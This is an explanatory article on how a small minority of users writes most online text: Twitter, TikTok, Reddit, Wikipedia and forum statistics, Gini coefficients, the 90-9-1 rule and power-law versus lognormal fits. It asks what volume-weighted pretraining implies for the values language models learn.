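# How a small minority writes most online text, and what that means for the values language models learn

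## What is counted, and how a language model learns from text

A small share of an online platform's users usually writes most of its text. In the summer of 2021, the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter (now X) produced 97% of all tweets by American adults, according to Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text, much of it from the open web. A model may therefore have learned more from a few people who write constantly than from the many who write little or nothing. Whether that pulls the opinions and moral judgments in its answers towards those of the most frequent writers depends partly on how one counts writers and their output, and partly on how training works.

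### Users, posts and lurkers

In an online forum with ten registered members, one member might write 60 posts in a month, five others might write 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2, and the remaining four might only read. All ten are users, and the four who only read are lurkers. Posts include comments and replies. The member with 60 posts is a prolific poster, a user who writes far more than the typical user of the same platform. Participation inequality is the unequal division of posts among users.

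Researchers differ in whom and what they count. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, studied the discussion site Reddit and counted as a user of a community anyone who commented there at least once in a given month, which excludes lurkers. The length of the period matters, since a person who posts only in December is a lurker for the other eleven months. The definition of a post matters too. Pew's count of tweets includes retweets, which mostly repeat someone else's words. A "user" is also strictly an account, and one person may have several.

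### Top shares and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure of participation inequality is the top share, the fraction of all posts that come from the most active users, such as the top 10%. In the ten-person forum, the top 10% is one person, who wrote 60% of the posts, and the top 20% wrote 80%. To interpret a top share, readers need to know whether the percentage refers to all members or only to those who posted. In a forum with 1,000 members, 900 of them lurkers, ten people might write 70% of the posts. Those ten are the top 1% of members and the top 10% of posters, so one researcher could report that the top 1% wrote 70% of the posts, another could report that the top 10% did, and both would be correct.

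The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes the whole distribution into account. *Employing the Gini coefficient to measure participation inequality* (van Mierlo, Hyatt and Ching, 2016) applied it to online health forums, where 0 means every member wrote the same number of posts and 1 means one person wrote them all. To calculate it, researchers rank users from least to most active and plot the share of posts written by the first 10%, the first 20%, and so on. If everyone wrote the same number of posts, the plot would be a straight diagonal. In the ten-person forum, the curve stays at zero through the first four members, then reaches 2% at the fifth, 20% at the eighth, 40% at the ninth and 100% at the tenth. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and this curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. For this forum, it is 0.75.

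Without the four lurkers, the same forum has a coefficient of 0.58, although no one's output has changed. Van Mierlo and colleagues and Machado and colleagues both calculated their coefficients among posters only, so their figures understate the inequality among everyone who reads. The highest possible coefficient also depends on group size. If one member of a ten-person forum wrote everything, the coefficient would be 0.9, not 1, so Machado and colleagues divide each result by the highest value possible for a community of that size.

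Very different forums can also have the same coefficient. Van Mierlo and colleagues obtained 0.33 both for a three-month period in which 29 people wrote 321 posts and for one in which 119 people wrote 2,867. In *Disproportionate Voices*, a study of comments on South Korea's largest news site, Kim and Noh (2025) note that the coefficient responds more to changes in the middle of the distribution than to changes at its ends, including the end with the most prolific posters. They therefore also report the Palma index, the ratio of the top 10% of commenters' output to that of the bottom 40%. This index is easier to interpret, but it works only among people who posted. In the ten-person forum, the bottom 40% wrote nothing, so the ratio is undefined.

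### The 1% rule

Popular accounts of participation inequality often quote a "1% rule" or "90-9-1 rule" instead of a measurement. Marketing bloggers Ben McConnell and Jackie Huba published the 1% rule in May 2006, saying that roughly 1% of a site's visitors create content for it. Front Porch Forum's *1% Rule does not apply here…* (2007) quotes their evidence. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, had reportedly told a library group that 0.7% of users made half of all edits and that 1.8% had written more than 72% of the articles. Bradley Horowitz of Yahoo had said that about 1% of Yahoo users start a discussion group.

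Wales's figures are top shares, while Horowitz's figure and McConnell and Huba's rule both measure the proportion of people who do something at all, regardless of how much they do. A comment under the Front Porch Forum post, signed "Ben" and evidently McConnell's, explains that the rule compares the number of people who created new content over a month or two with the number of all visitors in the same period. People who only respond to existing content, often about 10% of visitors, do not count as creators.

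Writers began to blur the distinction almost immediately. That same month, the marketing author Seth Godin linked to the rule in *Top 1%* (2006), a post on Seth's Blog, and summarized it as a claim about the share of contributions made by the top 1%. Charles Arthur called it "an emerging rule of thumb" in a July 2006 Guardian article, excerpted as *1% create, 10% comment, 89% just use*, and gave the split as one person who creates, ten who interact and 89 who only view.

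The 90-9-1 version comes from an October 2006 newsletter article by Jakob Nielsen, a website usability consultant. Slade (2007) reposted the article to a mailing list in *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*. Nielsen credited Will Hill, a former colleague at Bell Communications Research, with the first detailed study of participation inequality in the early 1990s. According to Nielsen, 90% of users in most online communities never contribute, 9% contribute a little, and 1% account for almost all of the activity. This combines two claims, one about how many people stay silent and one about how unevenly the rest write, and either could be true without the other.

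Nielsen wrote only that participation "often more or less follows" the rule, and the examples in his article vary a great deal. He gave Wikipedia's ratio as 99.8-0.2-0.003, which is rough because it compares the site's active contributors with its US visitors alone. He suggested that website designers might aim for 80-16-4. The best data in the article fit the rule poorly. In a study of more than two million messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, the most active 3% of posters wrote 25% of the messages, and people who posted only once wrote 27%.

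In *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, van Mierlo (2014) made an early attempt to test the rule properly, using forums for people dealing with problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. The forums had 63,990 registered members and 578,349 posts. The top 1% of members wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7% and everyone else wrote 1.7%. Van Mierlo concluded that the rule held. Posting was concentrated, but van Mierlo created the 1, 9 and 90 split by ranking members by output and cutting the list at those points, so the split itself is not a finding. The share of members who had posted at least once was 19.4%, about twice what the rule implies, and some 6,000 people who had posted were labelled "Lurkers". Anyone could read these forums without registering, so the true proportion of silent readers was higher than the membership list shows.

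Some communities are exceptions to the rule, with half or more of their members taking part. Front Porch Forum runs online forums that are each open only to the residents of one neighbourhood. In its flagship neighbourhood, about 90% of some 350 households had subscribed, and half of the subscribers had posted within six months. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a support group of 774 members in which 59.7% had joined the discussions. Even with such broad participation, ten members had written 42% of the posts.

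The 90-9-1 rule is a rule of thumb. Kim and Noh, writing nineteen years after Nielsen, still describe it as "not rigorously tested". Its most quoted number, the 90% who lurk, is less useful for studying language models, because lurkers leave no text for a model to learn from.

### How training works

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). A model learns from a collection of text called its training corpus, which typically contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, which include a lot of social media.

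Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The result is a base model (Stoltz and colleagues use the term "foundation model"), which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as instructions paired with good responses, or people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

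In its standard form, pretraining takes no account of who wrote what. The software tries to reduce the model's average error per token. If the corpus has N tokens, of which n₁ come from the first writer, n₂ from the second and so on, and if L₁, L₂ and so on are the model's average errors on each writer's text, then the overall error is

L = (n₁/N) × L₁ + (n₂/N) × L₂ + …

Under volume weighting, each writer counts in proportion to the amount of text they wrote. If all the posts in the ten-person forum were equally long, the prolific poster would have a weight of 0.60 and the member with two posts a weight of 0.02. Counting every writer equally would give each of the six posters about 0.17. The four lurkers have a weight of zero under any weighting, because they wrote nothing.

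Because the weights come from tokens, the length of posts matters as well as their number. If the prolific poster writes one-liners of ten tokens and the member with two posts writes essays of a thousand tokens each, the essayist supplies 2,000 tokens and the prolific poster 600. Most studies of platforms measure the share of posts written by the most active users, which is only a rough guide to those users' share of a corpus.

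Volume weighting happens by default when developers gather pages and train on whatever they contain. Descriptions of corpora do not usually give a number of writers. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six widely used corpora, gives their sizes in documents and tokens, such as 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens for C4, a cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl. Developers do intervene, mainly by filtering out unwanted pages and removing duplicates. Each duplicate left in the corpus counts again for its author, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over half the documents in some popular mixtures of sources have at least one duplicate. But filtering and deduplication operate on pages, so to make writers count equally, a developer would have to work out who wrote each page and then limit or scale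 down the text of those who wrote the most.

### The argument in four steps

The concern that a prolific minority shapes a model's values (the opinions and moral judgments its answers favour) is justified only if four claims are all true.

1. Writing is concentrated: a small share of users produces a large share of the text, and not merely a large number of reposts and one-word replies. If the striking figures came mostly from how researchers count lurkers or choose their periods, there would be little left to explain.

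2. Prolific posters hold different views from other people. Suppose the member with 60 posts had the same mix of opinions as the other nine. Counting the forum by volume or by person would then give the same picture of what its members think, however lopsided the writing.

3. Their text reaches the training corpus. It might not, since platforms can shut out the crawlers that collect pages and developers can filter out what the crawlers bring back. Even text that gets through may be a small amount next to books, news and reference works.

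4. The volume of text shapes the model's values. A model could learn to imitate prolific posters when a prompt resembles their writing without favouring their views anywhere else, or post-training could replace whatever leaning pretraining had left.

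## How much of online writing comes from the most active users

Researchers have measured how much of the output comes from the most active users on Twitter, TikTok, Facebook, Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon and many smaller forums. On all of the large sites, a minority of users produced at least half of it. That minority ranges from well under 1% of users to about a quarter, but much of the range comes from differences in who the researchers counted as a user, how long they tracked activity and what they counted as a post.

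### Twitter and TikTok

In most studies of participation, researchers download a site's posts and count the authors. The data therefore exclude people who never post but include companies, newspapers and automated accounts. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, instead asks members of a survey panel for their account names and then looks up what those accounts have posted.

*Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019) estimated that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the group's tweets. The median user in that 10% posted 138 times a month, and the median among the other 90% posted twice. The study identified 3,649 Twitter users in a panel that the survey firm Ipsos had recruited at random, and 90% of them agreed to share their account names. Removing accounts that did not exist or belonged to institutions left 2,791 people, and the study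 weighted this sample to match American adults on Twitter in age, education, party and other respects. Twitter supplied summary statistics for private accounts as well as public ones, so the sample included people who tweeted only to friends or never tweeted.

Pew's later figures are higher. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter*, published in October 2020, followed 3,518 public accounts for ten months and found that the top 10% wrote 92% of the tweets. This study left out private accounts and drew on different surveys from the earlier one. Either change could have affected the figure, so the increase may not mean that Twitter had become more concentrated. Pew's 97% figure for the top quarter of users in the summer of 2021 comes from a third sample, of 917 public accounts over three months. Users in that top quarter posted a median of 65 tweets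 a month, while the median for the other three quarters was zero.

Bestvater (2024), in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, repeated this analysis for TikTok. Of 2,745 adult users surveyed in August 2023, 869 gave a valid account name. The most active 25% had made 98% of the publicly visible videos. About half of users (52%) had posted a video, but only 40% had posted a publicly visible one, and the median poster had put up six public videos over the life of the account. Videos are not writing, so the result matters here mainly as evidence that Twitter is not a special case.

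Sampling people first also has limitations. The top tenth of 2,791 users is only about 280 people, so a few extremely busy accounts can shift the estimate. Volunteers may also differ from people who refuse. This is a bigger worry for the TikTok study, where fewer than a third of the people surveyed gave a usable account name, than for the 2019 Twitter study. The percentages cover only what American adults posted from personal accounts, so they don't show how much of Twitter as a whole came from news outlets, campaigns, companies or people in other countries.

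### Facebook, Amazon, Wikipedia, Reddit and news comments

In *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015) measured how small a group wrote half of a site's content, counting only people who had posted at least once. On Facebook, 7% of posters wrote half of the messages that people in New Orleans left on one another's profile pages over three years. On Twitter, 2.4% of posters wrote half of about 440 million tweets, a nearly complete set from March to May 2009. On Amazon, 4% of reviewers wrote half of the film reviews posted over 15 years. That share fell to 2.5% when the analysis included only reviews that at least one reader had marked as helpful, so even a mild quality filter increased the concentration.

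Membership of the top group was fairly stable. Of the accounts that wrote half of Twitter's output in April 2009, 66% had been in the equivalent group in March, 27% had been among the less active posters, and 7% had not tweeted that month.

Wikipedia is even more concentrated, at least by the figures Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper collected. Of its 20.8 million registered accounts, the 10,000 most active had made a third of all edits, and 2,005 people had started half of the English edition's 4.5 million articles. Neither number measures how much text those people wrote, since an edit can be a corrected comma and the person who starts an article may write only two sentences of the final version.

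Machado and colleagues analysed Reddit's complete record of comments for 2021, month by month. In a typical month, about ten million accounts commented. About half commented only once, while the most active 20% wrote 84% of the comments. The researchers left out the posts that start discussions, because comments are far more numerous and may follow a different pattern.

Comment sections on news seem less dominated by a few people. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) examines a decade of comments on news outlets' Facebook pages. At each of the eight outlets with usable data, the most active 1% of commenters wrote between 7% and 15% of the comments. Kim and Noh found that the most active 10% of commenters on Naver, the South Korean news site, wrote about half of the comments.

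Concentration can also fall over time. Volunteers on X write Community Notes, which add corrections or context to other people's posts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for authorship of these notes over the whole period. The coefficient was above 0.6 in 2021 and 2022, when a small group of early contributors wrote most of the notes, and dropped to about 0.5 from late 2023 as more people joined. Rating notes takes less effort than writing them, but it has stayed concentrated. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings, and that the inequality held steady in later years.

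### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether one platform is more unequal than another, mainly because some studies count people who read but don't post as users and others do not.

The share of posts written by the top 10% of users depends on whether lurkers, who read but don't post, count as users. Suppose that 100 people write 1,000 posts in a forum. The ten most active write 500, the next ten write 150, the next thirty write 230 and the last fifty write 120. The top 10% of posters therefore wrote 50% of the posts. If 100 lurkers also count as users, the top 10% is twenty people, who wrote 65% of the same posts. With 400 lurkers, the top 10% is fifty people, who wrote 88%. With 900 lurkers, the top 10% is everyone who posts, and their share is 100%.

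Pew's Twitter figures include lurkers, while the Reddit figures cover only users who commented in a given month. If Reddit had one lurker for every commenter, the people who wrote 84% of its comments would be the top 10% of users instead of the top 20%. Reddit would then look slightly more concentrated than Twitter did in the 2019 study. With nine lurkers for every commenter, the same people would be the top 2%. The comment data don't count lurkers, so they can't show which site is more concentrated.

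A few studies give enough detail to calculate a group's size both as a share of those who posted and as a share of all users. Each row below gives the two figures for one group, in that order.

| Platform | Source | Share of posters | Share of all users | What the group produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, March to May 2009 | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper | 2.4% | 0.7% | 50% of tweets |
| Facebook, New Orleans, three years | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper | 7% | 4% | 50% of messages |
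| Four health forums | van Mierlo | 5% | 1% | 74% of posts |
| Swedish narcolepsy group on Facebook | *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* | 2% | 1.3% | 42% of posts |
| TikTok, US adults | Bestvater | 63% | 25% | 98% of public videos |

TikTok's 98% is the most striking number in the last column and probably the least informative. Only 40% of users had posted a public video, so the top quarter of users includes well over half of everyone who had posted one. The 2009 Twitter figure isn't affected by users who never post, because it counts only people who tweeted, and a very small share of them wrote half of the tweets.

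Researchers can also measure participation against a group larger than a site's usual users. In *Who Contributes to the Knowledge Sharing Economy?*, Ramachandran and Chaintreau (2015) studied links to news articles on Twitter. They defined a news site's audience as everyone who had posted one of its links or received one from an account they followed. By that definition, 99% of a typical audience posted no links, and 0.1% of the audience for CNN's website produced half of the tweets that linked to it.

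In the Twitter and Facebook data, writing looks much more concentrated among posters when the study covers a longer period. In the 2009 Twitter data, the group that wrote half of the tweets was 5.8% of posters over one week, 3.7% over a month and 2.4% over three months. On Facebook, it shrank from 11.8% over one year to 6.8% over three. The top group on Twitter grew a little, from about 232,000 accounts over one week to 294,000 over three months. But the number of accounts with at least one tweet tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, because a longer period includes more of the people who tweet only now and then. As a share of all Twitter accounts, including those that didn't tweet, the top group rose from about 0.6% to 0.7%, so writing looked very slightly less concentrated among users as a whole.

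In 2021, roughly half of the posts from the most active quarter of Twitter users were in their own words. Pew Research Center found that 14% were original tweets, 33% were replies and 49% were retweets. Some of the other half may have been posted automatically. In the 2019 study, 25% of the most active tenth of users had allowed automated tools to post for them, compared with 15% of other users.

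Removing retweets would greatly reduce the volume, but it would not necessarily reduce the share that comes from the most active users, because less active users mostly reply and retweet too. It might even raise that share. Ramachandran and Chaintreau separated links that were new to Twitter from links that someone had already posted. They found that 0.1% of CNN's audience produced half of all the tweets. An equally small group produced 60% of the links that were new to Twitter, and a group of that size also produced almost 90% of the links that the poster had not already received from an account they followed.

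These sources of new material were often not the busiest accounts. About 90 accounts posted more than 400 links a month, and most of these belonged to institutions or professional journalists. Among the remaining accounts, less active users were more likely to post something that had not already reached them through Twitter. Ranking people by number of tweets would therefore pick out a partly different group from ranking them by original contributions.

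Concentration varies even within a single site in a single month. Machado and colleagues found that Reddit comments were more unequally divided in larger communities, although the increase slowed among the very largest. Chance could have produced this pattern, because a large community is more likely to include a rare, extremely active commenter. To check, the researchers simulated communities of different sizes by drawing commenters' monthly totals at random. The spread of activity in these communities barely changed with size, so chance does not explain the difference in the real ones. A study of Reddit's most popular communities will therefore find more inequality than one that samples all of them.

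The fairest comparison would apply one method to several platforms at once, and *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) comes closest to this. Concentration was high throughout and most apparent on X and on Gab, a smaller social network with a largely right-wing membership. It rose over time in several datasets, but there was no common trend. The study covers interactions in general, not only writing, and calculates its Gini coefficients from the logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of extreme values. The coefficients are therefore not comparable with the 0.68 for Community Notes, or with most other published coefficients.

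### Political content

Political tweets appear to come from fewer people than tweets in general. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (October 2019) analyzed 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 adults with public accounts posted in the year around the 2018 midterm elections. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, helped identify the 13% that concerned national politics. The top 10% of users wrote 97% of these. According to Pew's *A small group of prolific users*, the median user wrote no political tweets that year, and 69% wrote at most one.

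Under this definition, a tweet about abortion counted only if it also mentioned a national politician, party or institution, or an activity such as voting, but a birthday greeting to a member of Congress counted automatically. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter*, from June 2022, used a wider definition that included social issues and current events. It covered 942 users over 13 months, including the 2020 election. A third of all tweets were political under the wider definition, and the median user had posted three such tweets. The top quarter of users produced 99% of the political tweets, compared with 97% of all tweets in the separate 2021 study.

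The most active users write a larger share of political tweets than of other tweets partly because many people who tweet never mention politics. In a count of political tweets, these people have a total of zero, and they raise the top share just as lurkers did in the example above. Tweets about gardening would probably also come from a very small share of users. Testing whether politics is special requires comparing it with other subjects on the same site. Kim and Noh compared six areas of news on Naver and found the greatest inequality among commenters on political stories. That is better evidence than Pew's percentages, though it comes from one site in one country. On X and Gab, concentration was high whatever people were discussing, so politics may add only a little to an existing imbalance.

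Pew's most quoted figure on political tweeting, from its 2019 study, also needs careful reading. It found that 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics. Pew Research Center defined this group as people who had tweeted at least ten times in the year and mentioned national politics in at least a quarter of their tweets. Because the definition selected users partly for how political their tweets were, they were bound to account for a large share of political tweets. Their share of all tweets, only 20%, is more revealing. In Pew's other samples, a tenth of users wrote 80% or more of all tweets, so most of Twitter's volume must have come from prolific posters who wrote mainly about other things. The users who dominate political discussion therefore only partly overlap with those who dominate the site.

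Most political tweets from American adults were retweets, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about political tweets shared by U.S. adults* (2022). Engadget's *Pew confirms what we already knew* reports that 8% of original tweets were political, compared with more than 40% of retweets and quote tweets (retweets with a comment added). Counts of political tweets therefore reflect what prolific users pass on more than how much political text they write.

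Many people can join in even when the most active users write a large share of the text. Pew Research Center (2016) counted almost 100,000 online commenters who named a presidential candidate. Six in ten of them left just one such comment during the study, and a quarter left three or more.

### One person on many sites

Each of these studies measures activity within a single platform. Someone in the silent three quarters of Pew's Twitter users might write long reviews on Amazon or answer questions every evening in a health forum. We therefore can't infer from the top users' share of any single site how much of the web's text comes from the most prolific people overall, and that share could differ greatly from the figures for individual sites.

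Suppose the same 100 people use two sites of equal size, and on each site ten people write 80% of the posts in equal amounts. If the same ten lead on both sites, they write 80% of all posts. If a different ten lead on each site, the ten most prolific people overall write only about 41%. A researcher who studied either site alone would report 80% in both cases.

Usually nothing shows that accounts on different sites belong to the same person. Even within a platform, one person can be counted several times. In the study of news outlets on Facebook, researchers calculated the top 1% separately for each outlet, so a person who commented heavily on all eight pages would count as eight commenters. Reddit is easier to study because one username works in every community. Machado and colleagues added up each user's comments across the whole site and found that the totals were distributed differently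 from the counts within single communities. To cover the web as a whole, researchers would need something like Pew's method on a larger scale, with a random sample of people willing to share their account names for every site they use. In its Twitter and TikTok studies, Pew asked participants for an account on only one site.

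## Whether the distribution is a power law, and what produces it

Wojcik and Hughes found that the top tenth of American Twitter users wrote 80% of the tweets from American users, but this figure doesn't show how the tweets were divided within that tenth. A handful of accounts could have written nearly all of them, or thousands could have written a share each. Researchers usually describe online participation with one of two curves, the power law or the lognormal, which can give similar shares for the top 10% of users but very different shares for the top 0.1%.

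### Two curves with the same top 10%

Under a power law, the proportion of users who write x posts falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed negative exponent:

P(x) ∝ x^(−a)

If the exponent a is 2, people with 1,000 posts are a hundredth as common as people with 100. A lower exponent makes extremely prolific posters more common.

Suppose the rule holds from some minimum number of posts upwards. The fraction of users who write more than x posts then falls in proportion to x^(−(a−1)), and the fraction of all posts that come from those users falls in proportion to x^(−(a−2)). Combining the two gives the share of the most active fraction p of users, as long as a is above 2:

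share = p^((a−2)/(a−1))

With an exponent of about 2.11, the top 10% write 80% of the posts. The same split repeats within that group, so the top 1% write 80% of that 80%, or 64% of all posts, and the top 0.1% write 51%.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of users' outputs follow a bell curve. The share of the top fraction p is

share = Φ(s − z)

Here s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output, and z is the point on a standard bell curve that a fraction p of values exceed (1.28 for the top 10%, 2.33 for the top 1%). Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. If s is 2.12, the top 10% write Φ(0.84) of the text, which is again 80%. The top 1% write only 42%, because the split is less lopsided among the heaviest writers.

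| Most active users | Share under a power law (a = 2.11) | Share under a lognormal (s = 2.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Top 1% | 64% | 42% |
| Top 0.1% | 51% | 17% |
| Top 0.01% | 41% | 6% |

On a site with a million posters, the top 0.1% is a thousand people. If posts are equally long and a language model trains on all of them, those thousand people supply half of the site's text under the power law and a sixth under the lognormal. Both curves describe only people who post, so lurkers would have to be added separately. The Gini coefficient doesn't help tell the curves apart, because it is higher for the lognormal (0.87) than for the power law (0.82) even though the lognormal's top 0.1% write a third as much.

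The formula for the power law fails when the exponent is 2 or less. Muchnik, Pei and colleagues (2013), in *Origins of power-law degree distribution in the heterogeneity of human activity*, estimated an exponent of 1.75 for edits to the Spanish Wikipedia. At that value, the average output per person does not converge as the sample grows, because larger samples tend to include someone prolific enough to raise it. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) derives the consequences for software developers who contribute code to shared projects. The largest contributor's share of the work does not shrink toward zero as more people join, and total output grows in proportion to the number of contributors raised to the power 1/(a−1), where a is the exponent. At 1.75, doubling the number of contributors would multiply output by about 2.5. No real site could grow this way indefinitely,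 because there is a limit to how much one person can edit in a day.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Researchers often use a graph to argue that a site follows a power law. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log P(x) = −a log x + constant, so a power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Many have plotted their data this way, seen something close to a line, and estimated the exponent from its slope.

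Other distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on such a plot. A lognormal is a gentle arch, but a plot of post counts often cuts off its left side. The arch peaks at the median divided by e^(s²), and e^(s²) is about 90 when s is 2.12. Unless the median user has written more than 90 posts, the peak falls below one post, where there is nothing to plot. Blenn and Van Mieghem (2015), in *Are human interactivity times lognormal?*, found a similar effect in the time between successive actions on the news-sharing site Digg. The times at which users gained followers fitted a lognormal best when measured in seconds, but looked like a power law when grouped by the hour.

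The slope is unreliable even when the data come from a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, fitted a line to the histogram, and got an estimate of 1.5. At the far end of a histogram, most values of x have one user or none, and taking logarithms magnifies this noise. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, also found line-fitting biased and inaccurate.

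Both groups recommend maximum likelihood instead, which means choosing the exponent that would have made the observed data most probable. For a continuous quantity the answer is a simple formula:

a = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

The sum runs over the n users whose output xᵢ is at least x_min, the point where the power law is assumed to begin. Whole numbers such as post counts need a slightly different version of the formula. On the simulated data, the appropriate versions gave 2.49 and 2.50.

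Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting power law for any data, including data that look nothing like one, so the fit needs a separate test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any level of output, between the actual proportion of users above that level and the proportion the fitted power law predicts. Chance alone produces some gap, so Clauset and colleagues simulate many data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each and measure its gap. They reject the power law if fewer than one in ten of the simulated data sets have a gap as large as the real one. If they don't reject it, they compare it with other distributions, checking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

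### What happened when researchers ran the tests

On Slashdot, a technology news site with busy comment threads, whether the distribution looks like a power law depends on the statistical method. Kaltenbrunner, Gómez and colleagues (2007), in *Homogeneous temporal activity patterns in a large online communication space*, collected about 2.1 million comments by 93,636 commenters over a year. More than half of the commenters wrote three comments or fewer, and 93 people wrote more than 1,000 each. On logarithmic axes the data fell close to a line, with a correlation of −0.97 and an exponent of 1.79. Many studies would have accepted this as enough evidence for a power law. But maximum likelihood estimation gave an exponent of 1.5, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected the power law at the 0.1% level. A truncated lognormal, meaning a lognormal restricted to part of its range, fitted much better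 and covered all the commenters, with none discarded as outliers. The test covered the whole range, so it does not exclude a power law among the busiest commenters alone.

*Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A Portals* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2019) reports exponents of 4.2 for questions and 3.0 for answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, but includes no such test. If a power law with an exponent of 3.0 held from the first answer upwards, the top 1% would write 10% of the answers. In the data, the top 1% of users, ranked by questions and answers together, wrote 50.5%. Some users in that ranking only asked questions, so the group is more than 1% of the people who answered, but it would have to be a quarter of them for the formula to give half. Among the roughly 2.8 million people who had posted anything, the exponent also implies a maximum of about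 1,700 answers, while the actual maximum was 33,135. The exponents may describe some stretch of the data, but they are not a reliable basis for calculating top shares.

The largest set of tests concerns wikis, websites that their readers can edit. In *Participation in wiki communities*, Tenorio-Fornés, Arroyo and Hassan (2022) analysed all 6,676 wikis on the hosting service Fandom with at least 100 registered contributors, after removing automated accounts. A test of fit did not reject the power law in 83% of them. They then compared how well five curves fit each wiki, two curves at a time. One of the five, the truncated power law, is an ordinary power law multiplied by e^(−λx), which makes it fall faster at very high outputs.

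| Curve | Wikis where it beat all four rivals | Wikis where it lost to at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0% | 42% |
| Truncated power law | 9% | 3% |
| Lognormal | 0.6% | 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 0.03% | 22% |
| Exponential | 0% | 99% |

The truncated power law came out best, but it has two adjustable numbers and includes the ordinary power law as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well as the ordinary one. In about nine wikis out of ten, no curve beat all the others, mostly because several fitted about equally well. The clearest result is that the most active editors were rarer and less productive than a pure power law predicts. Tenorio-Fornés and colleagues suggest burnout as one possible reason, and the limit on how much anyone can edit as another.

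*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, from May 2026, covers more kinds of site but addresses an easier question. Its researchers assembled eight data sets from X, YouTube and Gab, ranging from 16,000 football videos to tens of millions of posts about the war in Ukraine. They split each into five-day windows, fitted a power law and an exponential to each window, and measured how far each curve was from the data. The power law was almost always closer. But an exponential is a weak alternative, because it gives the top 10% of users only about a third of the posts. The researchers did not fit a lognormal, and data from a lognormal would very probably also fit a power law better than an exponential.

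They also divided the average by the standard deviation, a ratio that equals 1 for an exponential distribution and approaches 0 when a few extreme values dominate. The ratio stayed low for likes and comments received, but it sometimes rose above 1 for the number of posts written, mainly on YouTube and in posts about NASA. The researchers think five days may be too short for anyone to build up an extreme number of posts. This agrees with the earlier Twitter and Facebook figures, where writing looked more concentrated among posters over longer periods.

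*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* concludes that the inequality comes from limited attention and is not an incidental product of algorithms or users' preferences. Its evidence is that concentration changed little over time within each data set. But concentration was also very similar across topics on the same platform, which the paper attributes to platform-specific causes such as recommendation systems. All three platforms promote some posts over others, so their data cannot show how unequal participation would be on a site without such promotion.

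Overall, the better tests favour curves with thinner extremes than a pure power law. So the figures in the second column of the first table are probably too high for the very top groups, by an amount that will vary from site to site.

### How the inequality could arise

A heavy-tailed distribution can arise because people post at different rates and stay for different lengths of time, even if no one becomes more active over time. A person's total output is their rate multiplied by their time on the site, so totals vary much more widely than either factor alone. Hogg and Szabo (2008), in *Diversity of Online Community Activities*, tested this on Essembly, a site where members posted political statements and voted on them. Their data contained 1.3 million votes from 15,424 users, but most users left within a day, so the model covers the 4,762 who stayed longer and cast most of the votes.

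Among these users, rates of activity followed a lognormal distribution with an s of 1.70. The time they stayed followed an exponential distribution with an average of 124 days, as if everyone had the same chance of leaving each day, about 0.8%. The top 10% would have accounted for about 33% of the activity if users had differed only in how long they stayed, and 66% if they had differed only in their rates. With both differences, the share is about 75%. Hogg and Szabo describe the combined result as a power law. Strictly, the product of these two distributions has a thinner tail than any power law, but the difference would be hard to see on a site of this size. Their data are mainly votes, which take less effort than writing.

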